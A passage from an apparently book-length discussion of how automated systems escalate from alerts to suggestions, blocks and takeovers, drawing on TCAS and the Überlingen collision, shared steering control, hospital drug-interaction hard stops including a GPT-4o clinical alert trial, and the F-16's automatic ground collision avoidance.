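Dark glasses or low sun may hide a driver's eyes, and a driver who turns to check a blind spot may seem distracted. The escalation sequence partly corrects such errors, because each request is also a test that an attentive person can easily pass. But the car has to be able to detect the response. If the camera can't see the driver's eyes, looking back at the road will not end an eyes-on request, because the same camera has to detect that the driver has looked back.

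The direct control alert avoids this problem because the driver answers it by steering. Regulation 171 allows carmakers to skip this alert, but there is a good reason to keep at least one alert that the driver can answer through a different sensor before the machine takes over. The driver can also switch the system off at any time.

The opposite error, mistaking an inattentive driver for an attentive one, has no such correction. A driver who faces forward with a hand on the wheel gets no request, so the car never tests whether they would respond. The car could request a response at intervals, as vigilance devices on trains do. If requests came every two minutes, a driver whose mind had wandered would travel for an average of one minute, or about 2.2 km at 130 km/h, before the next one. Attentive drivers would get 30 needless requests an hour, and many would eventually answer without thinking.

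A request that takes some knowledge of the traffic to answer is a better test of attention. A proposed lane change comes close, because the driver should look in the mirror before confirming it, and the car can detect whether they did. When the car starts the lane change itself, the driver no longer has to confirm it, so the car loses that evidence of attention.

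## Offering suggestions and sharing control

Under Regulation 171, some lane changes need the driver's consent and others go ahead unless the driver intervenes. All the kinds of help between an alert and a machine takeover can usefully be sorted by what happens when the person does nothing.

| Kind of help | If the person does nothing | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion that needs consent | Nothing happens | Decides, and sometimes acts |
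| Suggestion with a veto | The machine acts after a set time | Can refuse in time |
| Command | Nothing happens, though the rules oblige the person to act | Carries out the action |
| Shared control | The machine's force moves the wheel or pedal | Adds to the force or resists it |

### Consent and veto

The shortcut button in the Munich helicopter needs the pilot's consent. An experimental assistant at Delft University of Technology instead gave air traffic controllers a veto. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject a proposed change of course, and if they did neither, the machine carried it out.

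Being able to veto a system's proposals gives a person control only if there is time to judge them. When a proposal goes ahead before the person has judged it, the machine has in practice taken over. Suppose a controller needs 6 seconds to judge each proposal, and three arrive together, each set to go ahead after 15 seconds unless vetoed. The controller finishes judging the first after 6 seconds and the second after 12, but the third goes ahead before the controller has finished judging it. If the controller is busy with something else for the first 10 seconds, all three go ahead unjudged.

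A longer time limit for answering a proposal helps only if the hazard leaves enough time. The limit has to end by the last safe moment, so extending it means making the proposal earlier, when the machine has less evidence that anyone needs it. If a proposal will probably go unanswered, the designer might as well apply the threshold for a machine takeover from the start. Automation bias can also make consent a formality if it leads people to press "accept" without checking.

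### A suggestion that became a command

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, independently of air traffic control. Its first step, a *traffic advisory*, announces "traffic, traffic" and marks the other aircraft on a display. Its second, a *resolution advisory*, tells the pilot how to change the aircraft's vertical speed, for example by climbing. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, pilots must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory, which is only meant to help them see the other aircraft and prepare for a resolution advisory.

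The nominal times before the aircraft are closest depend on altitude.

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None | – |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 10 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 15 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 15 s |
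| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 13 s |

Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time remaining, but this simple calculation fails when one aircraft slowly drifts towards another. At a closing speed of 36 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to only 0.35 nautical miles, and a small turn could close that gap almost at once. TCAS therefore uses a modified time:

modified time = (distance − D² ÷ distance) ÷ closing speed

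D is a safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles for resolution advisories at high altitude. With this correction, the aircraft in the slow encounter reach the 35-second threshold at about 1.3 nautical miles. In a head-on encounter at 900 knots, the correction hardly matters, and the aircraft reach the threshold at about 8.9 nautical miles.

To choose a direction, TCAS calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if its own pilot climbed or descended. It assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, accelerates at a quarter of gravity and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. With 35 seconds' notice, the pilot would climb or descend about 710 feet. Each further second of delay reduces this by 25 feet. TCAS normally picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest instruction that gives enough. It can strengthen or reverse the instruction later.

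Although it is called an advisory, pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. One reason is that when both aircraft have TCAS and receive resolution advisories, the two systems choose compatible directions. A pilot who then does the opposite can create a greater danger than if neither aircraft had the equipment.

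Pilots have some reason to doubt a resolution advisory, but EUROCONTROL considers it impossible for the crew to tell a nuisance advisory from a necessary one at the time. It reports that in over two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft still had the required air traffic control separation when the advisory began. Most cases occur as an aircraft climbs or descends towards its assigned altitude, because TCAS doesn't account for the autopilot being about to level off.

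### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
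| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's pilot is already starting to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
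| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | Both aircraft, still descending, collide at 34,890 ft |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed both instructions, so a louder or clearer advisory would probably not have helped. They had to choose between the controller and TCAS within seconds, and the rules did not settle which to follow. According to BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS had told them to climb. BFU also found underlying causes. The regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the control centre's management had for years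 tolerated a single controller working at night. When the controller gave the two instructions to descend, neither crew had yet reported its TCAS instruction.

The interval of about 13 seconds between the two steps was also a problem for the crew. It is meant to give pilots time to prepare, but it also gave a human controller time to issue a competing instruction, which the pilot had begun to follow when TCAS issued its own. If a sequence ends in a command, people need to know beforehand whose command takes priority. Under the present rule, the pilot follows TCAS, and once the pilot reports this, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

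### How well pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 first resolution advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, using a year of European radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours. A shorter article on the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski), reports that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases, pilots flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the advisory. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

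A pilot in level flight who reacts after exactly 5 seconds and accelerates as recommended needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute, so even a textbook response narrowly fails the 8-second test. The radar data also update only every 4 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration, and checked again after 12 and 16 seconds.

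Results improved markedly at 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Instructions to climb or descend remained a problem however long they lasted. FlightGlobal reported that compliance with them never exceeded 30%, and that opposite reactions, which slow measurement can't explain, reached 22%.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. They may have misunderstood the display, trusted their eyes or the controller, or judged the advisory unnecessary. Pilots who followed advisories correctly increased the vertical distance between aircraft, while those who followed them incorrectly reduced it.

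Measured compliance also depends on how strictly it is defined. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can now fly the TCAS resolution advisory. If the autopilot is on when the advisory begins, the pilot can leave it on and check that the vertical speed changes correctly. The pilot can also fly by hand, following guidance on the display. With the autopilot engaged, TCAS goes from an alert to a machine takeover that the pilot can cancel. The aircraft then carries out the manoeuvre even if the pilot freezes or can't decide whether to follow TCAS or the air traffic controller.

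The machine is expected to help by responding consistently, so it doesn't have to react faster than a good pilot. EUROCONTROL gives its maximum delay as 3, 4 or 5 seconds, with stronger acceleration for the longer delays. The function is standard on the A350 and A380, and by September 2021 about a third of A320-family and A330 aircraft were using it.

The evidence for automatic responses is mixed. Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic resolution advisory increased full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A pilot who sees the machine steering towards that altitude has an understandable reason to intervene.

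Airbus also has a function that acts at the first step, the traffic advisory. If an advisory sounds while the autopilot or its display guidance is managing a climb or descent, the aircraft approaches its selected altitude more slowly. This can prevent a needless resolution advisory when another aircraft is 1,000 feet above or below that altitude. The function doesn't change where the aircraft is going, so it interferes little with the crew's plan.

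### Sharing control through forces

The machine can also push on the controls while the person is holding them. *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations* (Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues) uses the term *shared control* to mean that driver and machine act together on the vehicle's movement through something both can move, such as the steering wheel. The driver feels the machine's suggestion as a force and either yields or pushes back.

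The simplest force law treats the machine as a spring attached to the wheel:

machine's torque = stiffness × (machine's target angle − actual angle)

With an invented stiffness of 0.2 newton metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 15 degrees from the machine's target has to resist 3 newton metres. Doubling the stiffness doubles that torque. To ensure that the driver can always overpower the machine, a designer also has to cap the torque, because otherwise it grows as the wheel moves further from the target.

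The driver's arms behave roughly like a second spring, pulling towards the angle the driver wants. Ignoring the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles at a weighted average:

actual angle = (machine stiffness × machine's target + driver stiffness × driver's target) ÷ (sum of both stiffnesses)

If the driver lets go, the driver's stiffness falls to zero and the wheel moves to the machine's target. The same control law therefore acts as a gentle suggestion when the driver has a firm grip and as a takeover when the driver has fainted, with no separate decision to escalate.

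Averaging the driver's and the machine's steering inputs is dangerous when they choose different good options. If the machine tries to steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the driver tries to steer 10 degrees right with equal force, the wheel stays straight and the car hits the obstacle. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues call for *arbitration* to resolve such conflicts, a quick negotiation that ends in one clear decision. In their prototype, sensors measure the driver's grip, and a tighter grip gives the driver a larger share of control. In an emergency, the driver can also regain control by steering, braking or accelerating against the machine.

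Designers have to decide whether to apply the force all the time or only after an error. *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) compared the two in a driving simulator with 32 people. Two versions pushed only when the car was more than 0.5 m from its ideal path, and two pushed continuously, one of them twice as strongly as the other. All four prevented errors larger than 0.7 m. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to its path, but when the researchers switched it off without warning, driving briefly got worse. The versions that pushed only after an error had no such after-effect.

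That result favours escalation for keeping the driver's own steering intact and continuous force for precise driving. It comes from a short simulator session, so the after-effect might be larger or smaller after months of use.

### Four ways to slow a driver down

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system reads the speed limit from signs or a map and responds when the driver exceeds it. Carmakers can choose among four responses.

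| Option | What happens above the limit | Equivalent step |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A visual signal, then a sound if the speeding continues | Alert |
| Vibration | A visual signal, then a vibration if the speeding continues | Alert |
| Pedal force | The accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot | Shared control |
| Speed control | The car reduces engine power | Machine takeover that the driver can cancel |

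With all four options, the driver can still go faster and can switch the system off until the next time the car starts, which is sensible because the car may misread a sign. But the rule makes the options appear more interchangeable than they are. If the driver does nothing, the car keeps speeding after a warning sound but slows down under speed control, and the driver then has to press the accelerator further to exceed the limit.

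The pedal lies between these two. Its force indicates which way to move the foot and makes the correct movement slightly easier, whereas a driver who hears a sound has to work out what it refers to. For a hazard as common as mild speeding, a force the driver can push through is a reasonable compromise if it isn't so annoying that people switch it off.

### Support triggered by poor decisions

IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tested the Delft assistant mentioned earlier. The assistant looked for decisions likely to create more work later, rather than estimating the controller's workload. Busy controllers sometimes solve one conflict between aircraft in a way that creates another, and the assistant was meant to interrupt such chains of conflicts.

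A conflict means that two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. After each command, the assistant counted the conflicts and compared the result with four alternatives, which were turning either aircraft left or right. A command was "self-complicating" if it added more conflicts than the best alternative would have. After one, two or three such commands, depending on the condition, the assistant offered solutions for 30 seconds, each with the 15-second veto. In a fourth condition, participants worked without this help.

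The 18 participants were students and staff in aerospace engineering with some training in air traffic control. IJtsma and colleagues left out two who performed much worse than the rest. Each remaining participant worked through the same 15-minute traffic scenario in all four conditions, with the airspace rotated so that they wouldn't recognise it. About 11 aircraft were in the sector at a time, all at the same altitude, and participants could change only the aircraft's headings.

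| Measure | Effect of giving support sooner | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the participant created | Fewer | Yes |
| Short-term conflict alerts | Fewer | Yes |
| Heading changes carried out | Fewer | Yes |
| All actions, including answers to proposals | About the same | No |
| Overall workload rating | No clear pattern | No |
| Effort and frustration | Higher | No |
| Acceptance of the assistant | Slightly lower | No |

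Giving support after a single poor decision made the traffic safer and more orderly, but the participants did not feel less busy. They rated mental demand slightly lower and frustration higher, and they spent the time they saved on heading changes answering proposals. They accepted about 85% of the proposals, so their frustration did not come from constant disagreement.

Participants explained that they often created a conflict on purpose, intending to turn one of the aircraft again later. One had "another plan in my head (looking a step ahead in time)". The assistant treated each command as final, so it counted the first half of a two-part plan as a mistake. IJtsma and colleagues had designed its proposals to resemble the way expert controllers work, but a proposal can do that and still not fit what a particular controller is about to do. CAMA had faced the same problem in telling pilots'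 errors from their intentions.

The rises in frustration and falls in acceptance are tentative trends, as the analysis included only 16 people. IJtsma and colleagues expect professional controllers to tolerate the assistant less well, because they have more elaborate plans for it to disrupt. However, professionals might tolerate it better because they would trigger it less often.

### Helping people understand or helping them decide

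IJtsma and colleagues conclude that it may be better to help controllers integrate information and leave the decisions to them. The assistant could, for instance, plot which pairs of aircraft will come close and when. Such a display wouldn't depend on predicting what the controller intends. The experiment found a problem with suggestions, but it didn't test whether this kind of display works better.

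*Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) used a driving simulator to compare three interfaces for people supervising a partly automated car. The first used only sound warnings, the second added information behind the steering wheel, and the third used light to direct attention outside the car, with seat vibration when the driver had to intervene. The lights helped drivers detect hazards and understand the situation in some scenarios, but neither the second nor the third interface helped drivers intervene better than sound alone.

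The largest body of evidence comes from experiments on the *degree of automation*, which rises as the machine moves from gathering information towards acting, and as it does more of each function. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that a higher degree improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. It also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions, as an assistant does when it moves from alerts to suggestions.

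Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that this trade-off applies to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test what happens when automation fails. The disagreement matters for escalation because many of the laboratory studies gave simple tasks to people new to them, whereas assistant systems mostly help trained people with complicated jobs.

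The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to be cautious about constant suggestions, but it is a weaker argument against occasional ones, because they leave the person deciding most of the time. TCAS is also a poor model for routine advice, because its instruction concerns one urgent danger, lasts less than a minute and leaves no time to compare plans. The Delft controllers had several minutes and several acceptable solutions, so a display of future conflicts could have helped them without replacing their plans. With less time left, the person's longer plan matters less and a specific instruction becomes more useful.

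## Blocking an action: hard stops in medicine

A TCAS advisory gives the pilot a specific action to carry out within seconds. Drug-ordering software usually has more time, and it can prevent harm without identifying the right action, by blocking a wrong one, such as an order for two drugs that are dangerous together.

A machine takeover causes harm when the machine does the wrong thing, whereas a block causes harm when it leaves a patient without a needed drug until somebody notices. A driver feels needless braking at once, but a missed antibiotic may have no visible effect for hours. The software can easily block an order before the last safe moment, since it only has to act before the order goes through. After that, there is a second deadline, the time by which the patient must have the drug or a substitute.

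### From display to hard stop

| Step | What the prescriber must do to continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing | Easy to miss |
| Interruptive alert | Close a pop-up | Closing it becomes a habit |
| Soft stop | Enter a reason | Giving a reason becomes a habit too |
| Near-hard stop | Certify the need in a deliberately inconvenient way | Can delay treatment that the patient needs |
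| Hard stop | Get a third party's approval or order something else | Can delay it for longer if the third party is hard to reach |

The meaning of "hard stop" varies between studies. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes it as a block that the user either cannot lift or can lift only by taking a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that the prescriber must respond to before continuing, which would include the soft stop in the table.

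*Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) tested the two mildest steps on 12 hospital clinicians. The software recommended a heart failure drug, either in a pop-up or through a link in a sidebar. Seven of the 12 didn't quickly notice the link, and four of those seven had already seen the same advice as a pop-up. The clinicians noticed the pop-up but found it got in the way. One doctor suggested starting with the link and showing the pop-up only if nobody had opened the link by the end of the day. That delay would be acceptable for a drug the patient should start this week, but not for a warning about a dangerous drug combination that a nurse may give within the hour.

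### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, and 58 of them found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 8 of the 13 randomized trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Alerts about drug interactions did worse than most kinds, improving prescribing in only 5 of the 10 studies where their effect could be isolated. Most of the studies fell short on quality, and 84% did not report patient outcomes.

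Bell and colleagues also cite an older finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, the medical term for a drop in compliance after too many needless alerts. Because the hazards are rare, most alerts can be false even when the software works as designed.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are making mistakes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions at a teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed these decisions and recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pairing, of two kinds of blood thinner, produced half of the alerts. If the alerts had been hard stops, they would have blocked the overridden orders, even though pharmacists saw no need to change about 97% of them.

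Hospitals find it hard to remove alerts like these. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, including clinicians who receive alerts and staff who design or approve them. Safety leaders worried much more about a missing alert than about a needless one. The information systems team reviewed alerts that clinicians almost never accepted, but had to take them back to the committees that had requested them. As a result, the hospital retired at most two alerts a month out of thousands.

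### The two Philadelphia trials

One response to alert fatigue is to make alerts harder to dismiss. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested two strengths of this approach in two randomized trials involving warfarin, both of which began in August 2006. Warfarin prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding.

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial of a near-hard stop on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the near-hard stop or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians in the near-hard stop group could get past the block only by certifying, in a deliberately inconvenient way,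 that the patient needed both drugs.

The companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), involved 1,963 clinicians and tested a softer alert about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*, prescribers had to pause and enter a reason for going ahead. The control group saw a commercial passive alert.

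| Drug combined with warfarin | What the clinician met | Alerts | Clinician did not reorder the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Near-hard stop | 194 | 57.2% |
| Antibiotic | Usual pharmacist intervention | 148 | 13.5% |
| Painkiller | Soft stop | 464 | 25% |
| Painkiller | Passive alert | 560 | 28% |

The soft stop made no detectable difference. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from a reduction of about 30% in the odds of an inappropriate order to a doubling, but it does not support the idea that asking for a reason makes people reconsider. The near-hard stop had a very large effect, though the comparison may overstate it. The researchers counted only whether the clinician reordered the drug within ten minutes, so they would have missed an order that a pharmacist got changed an hour later.

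The university's review board stopped the antibiotic trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard stop group had received treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

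### Why the block worked and caused delays

Both results came from making the exception inconvenient. The software couldn't distinguish a careless order from a considered one, so it made both equally difficult. A clinician who had overlooked the interaction would drop the order, as intended, but one who had a good reason and little time might also drop it or leave it for later. The trial counted both cases as a "desired response", so its main result would have looked better when a doctor gave up on ordering a needed antibiotic.

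Good reasons for prescribing both drugs were not especially rare. Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year at its hospitals receive both, which is sometimes appropriate, for instance for patients with HIV. In 83 of the 194 cases in the near-hard stop group, clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes despite the inconvenience.

When a system blocks a drug combination, the prescriber must also choose which of the two drugs to give up. Bell and colleagues quote the trial's description of the warfarin cases as "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation". A block that offered a suitable replacement for the antibiotic would probably have been safer, because the prescriber could then have kept the patient on warfarin.

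At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped the drug after about 26 of the 194 alerts. They dropped it after 111, so the near-hard stop prevented about 85 more combinations, or 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the combination is. If 2% of them would have caused serious bleeding, the block prevented fewer than two cases. If the figure is 10%, it prevented eight or nine, and four delays without lasting harm seem acceptable. Stopping the trial was understandable, but it doesn't show that the block did more harm than good.

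### Matching the interruption to the danger

Hospitals can reserve strong interruptions for the most serious problems, a practice called *tiering*. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared how hospital clinicians had responded to interaction alerts with and without tiers. According to the summary in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without.

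This evidence is weaker than it seems because the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and persuasion alone rarely gets 100% of people to do anything. If the top tier blocked the order outright, the figure would show only that clinicians could not get past it. According to Khan and Schnipper, tiering also raised acceptance of moderate alerts, which is more encouraging because it suggests that clinicians pay more attention to the remaining alerts when the software doesn't present all alerts as equally urgent.

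The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed thought alerts should interrupt them more when the problem was more critical, and they accepted hard stops for critical events. They also said they were more likely to click through alerts during urgent work such as writing admission orders.

However, severity alone does not justify an interruption, so an alert's tier should also depend on how often the alert is right. The clinicians said they would tolerate false alarms for something as serious as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Yet they called sepsis alerts unhelpful more often than any others, because those alerts were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new.

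According to TechTarget, Powers and colleagues concluded in a systematic review that hard stops have an important role but need careful checks for possible harm. In one of the studies reviewed, clinicians accepted hard stops well, probably because they seldom encountered them.

### Alerts filtered by AI

Older software mostly applies fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs. Machine learning can use more of the patient's record. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested a system that gave alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 57% of the alerts. The study had no comparison group, and clinicians could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the treatment. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a machine-learning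 system produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the rule-based one.

The largest trials come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. GPT-4o, a large language model, checks the clinician's notes throughout each visit. A green mark means it has found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can then leave the order unchanged, so the red pop-up is still an alert, not a hard stop.

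Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Physicians who did not know whether the clinician had the tool rated a sample of the records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, though two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

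At first, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. In 35–40% of visits, at least one part of the notes was still red when the software last checked it. The rate was similar for clinicians without the tool, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not show them. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. These changes got clinicians to respond to more red alerts, although they could still proceed without doing so. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it.

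Penda considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. The software now runs the check as soon as the clinician leaves a field in the record. Penda added the green mark because, without it, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and measured their outcomes. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could easily be due to chance. One of the researchers told NPR that detecting a meaningful effect would take about 139,000 patients (*This AI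 tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

The trial also suggests that the model's advice deserved more attention than clinicians gave it, but was not reliable enough to enforce by blocking orders. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. In 42 cases they considered it somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Bad advice in an alert does little harm if the clinician recognises it, but a hard stop would have held up the clinician's own plan in all 42 cases. Clinicians did not follow the advice at all in 23% of cases, and the experts considered most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

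### When a hard stop is justified

Horvitz's threshold for acting can be adapted to give the share of blocked orders that must be mistakes for a hard stop to do more good than harm:

minimum share = cost of delay ÷ (cost of delay + harm prevented)

In the following invented example, stopping a mistaken order is worth 100, and each hour without a needed drug costs 10.

| Time needed to get an exception | Cost of blocking a needed order | Minimum share of mistakes |
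|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1 | 1% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 9% |
| 6 hours | 60 | 38% |
| 24 hours | 240 | 71% |

At the teaching hospital, pharmacists wanted to change 3.2% of the orders that prescribers had insisted on placing. With these values, a hard stop on those orders would be justified only if a prescriber could get an exception within about 20 minutes.

A block therefore suits orders that are almost never right, such as a dose that no patient should have. It also works better when a good substitute exists, because the patient can still be treated. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, one expert argued that people should accept less risk from a drug combination when an alternative is easy to use.

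Someone with the authority to approve the remaining exceptions has to be available day and night. After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals kept their usual practice, in which a pharmacist calls any prescriber who orders both drugs. This puts the extra work on the pharmacist instead of a busy doctor. Pharmacists can also screen alerts before they reach doctors. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which this raised the share of valid alerts from 20.1% to 71%.

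If prescribers can approve their own exceptions, doing so should require thought but little time. For example, the software could ask when the patient will next have a blood-clotting test. A doctor who has already considered the drug interaction can answer in seconds, but one who has overlooked it has to stop and think.

Before switching on a block, a hospital can run it silently for a few weeks, as Khan and Schnipper's hospital does with new alerts, and have pharmacists judge the orders it would have stopped. A silent run can reveal needless blocks but not delays, because it doesn't hold up any orders. Once the block is live, somebody has to check what happened to each patient. The Philadelphia near-hard stop fired about once a day across two hospitals, rarely enough for a pharmacist to follow up every case. The software could help by checking a few hours after each block whether the patient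 had received the drug or a substitute, and alerting the pharmacist if not.

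## Taking control and giving it back

When a fighter pilot blacks out in a dive, the machine has to pull the aircraft up itself, because a hard stop would not keep it from hitting the ground. The machine then has to hand back an aircraft that the pilot can safely fly.

The F-16 has had a system that does this, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. The US Air Force had tried six earlier warning systems. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not save an unconscious pilot, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

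Burns's laboratory developed the replacement, so it had a stake in the comparison. But her explanation fits the task. Ground proximity warnings did reduce such crashes among airliners, which have two pilots and do not turn hard enough to make the pilots faint.

### Acting only when the escape path is about to close

Auto GCAS repeats the same loop throughout the flight:

1. It works out the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation.
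2. It scans a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before takeoff, and draws a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g).
4. It compares that path with the profile. If the path clears the ground, the system does nothing. If the path is about to touch, the system flies the recovery.

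The comparison uses the recovery path rather than the aircraft's current path, so a pilot can dive straight at a target without triggering anything, as long as a pull-up would still work.

No fixed height could do the same job. In the simplified example below, a fighter dives at 200 m/s with its wings already level, and the pull-up gives it a net upward acceleration of 4 g. The last two columns show the aircraft's height 1.5 and 0.5 seconds before the pull-up has to start.

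| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height with 1.5 s to spare | Height with 0.5 s to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 140 m | 290 m | 190 m |
| 60° | 510 m | 770 m | 600 m |

A system that always acted at 600 m would rescue the pilot in the steep dive but interrupt the one in the shallow dive about four seconds too early. The F-22 fighter nevertheless has a simpler version that uses a preset altitude.

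Burns's team found that pilots who dived at the ground from many angles in tests did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, which Air Force Magazine gives as time to impact. Auto GCAS acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of *available reaction time* remain, which is the time left before the recovery has to start. The two figures are comparable only if the 1.5 seconds is also reaction time. In the table, an aircraft with half a second of reaction time left is still about 2 to 3.5 seconds from the ground on its present course.

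Air Force test teams use a similar limit. They consider a margin below 2.5 seconds high risk and require a trusted automatic recovery system below 1.5 seconds, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the FAA by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024).

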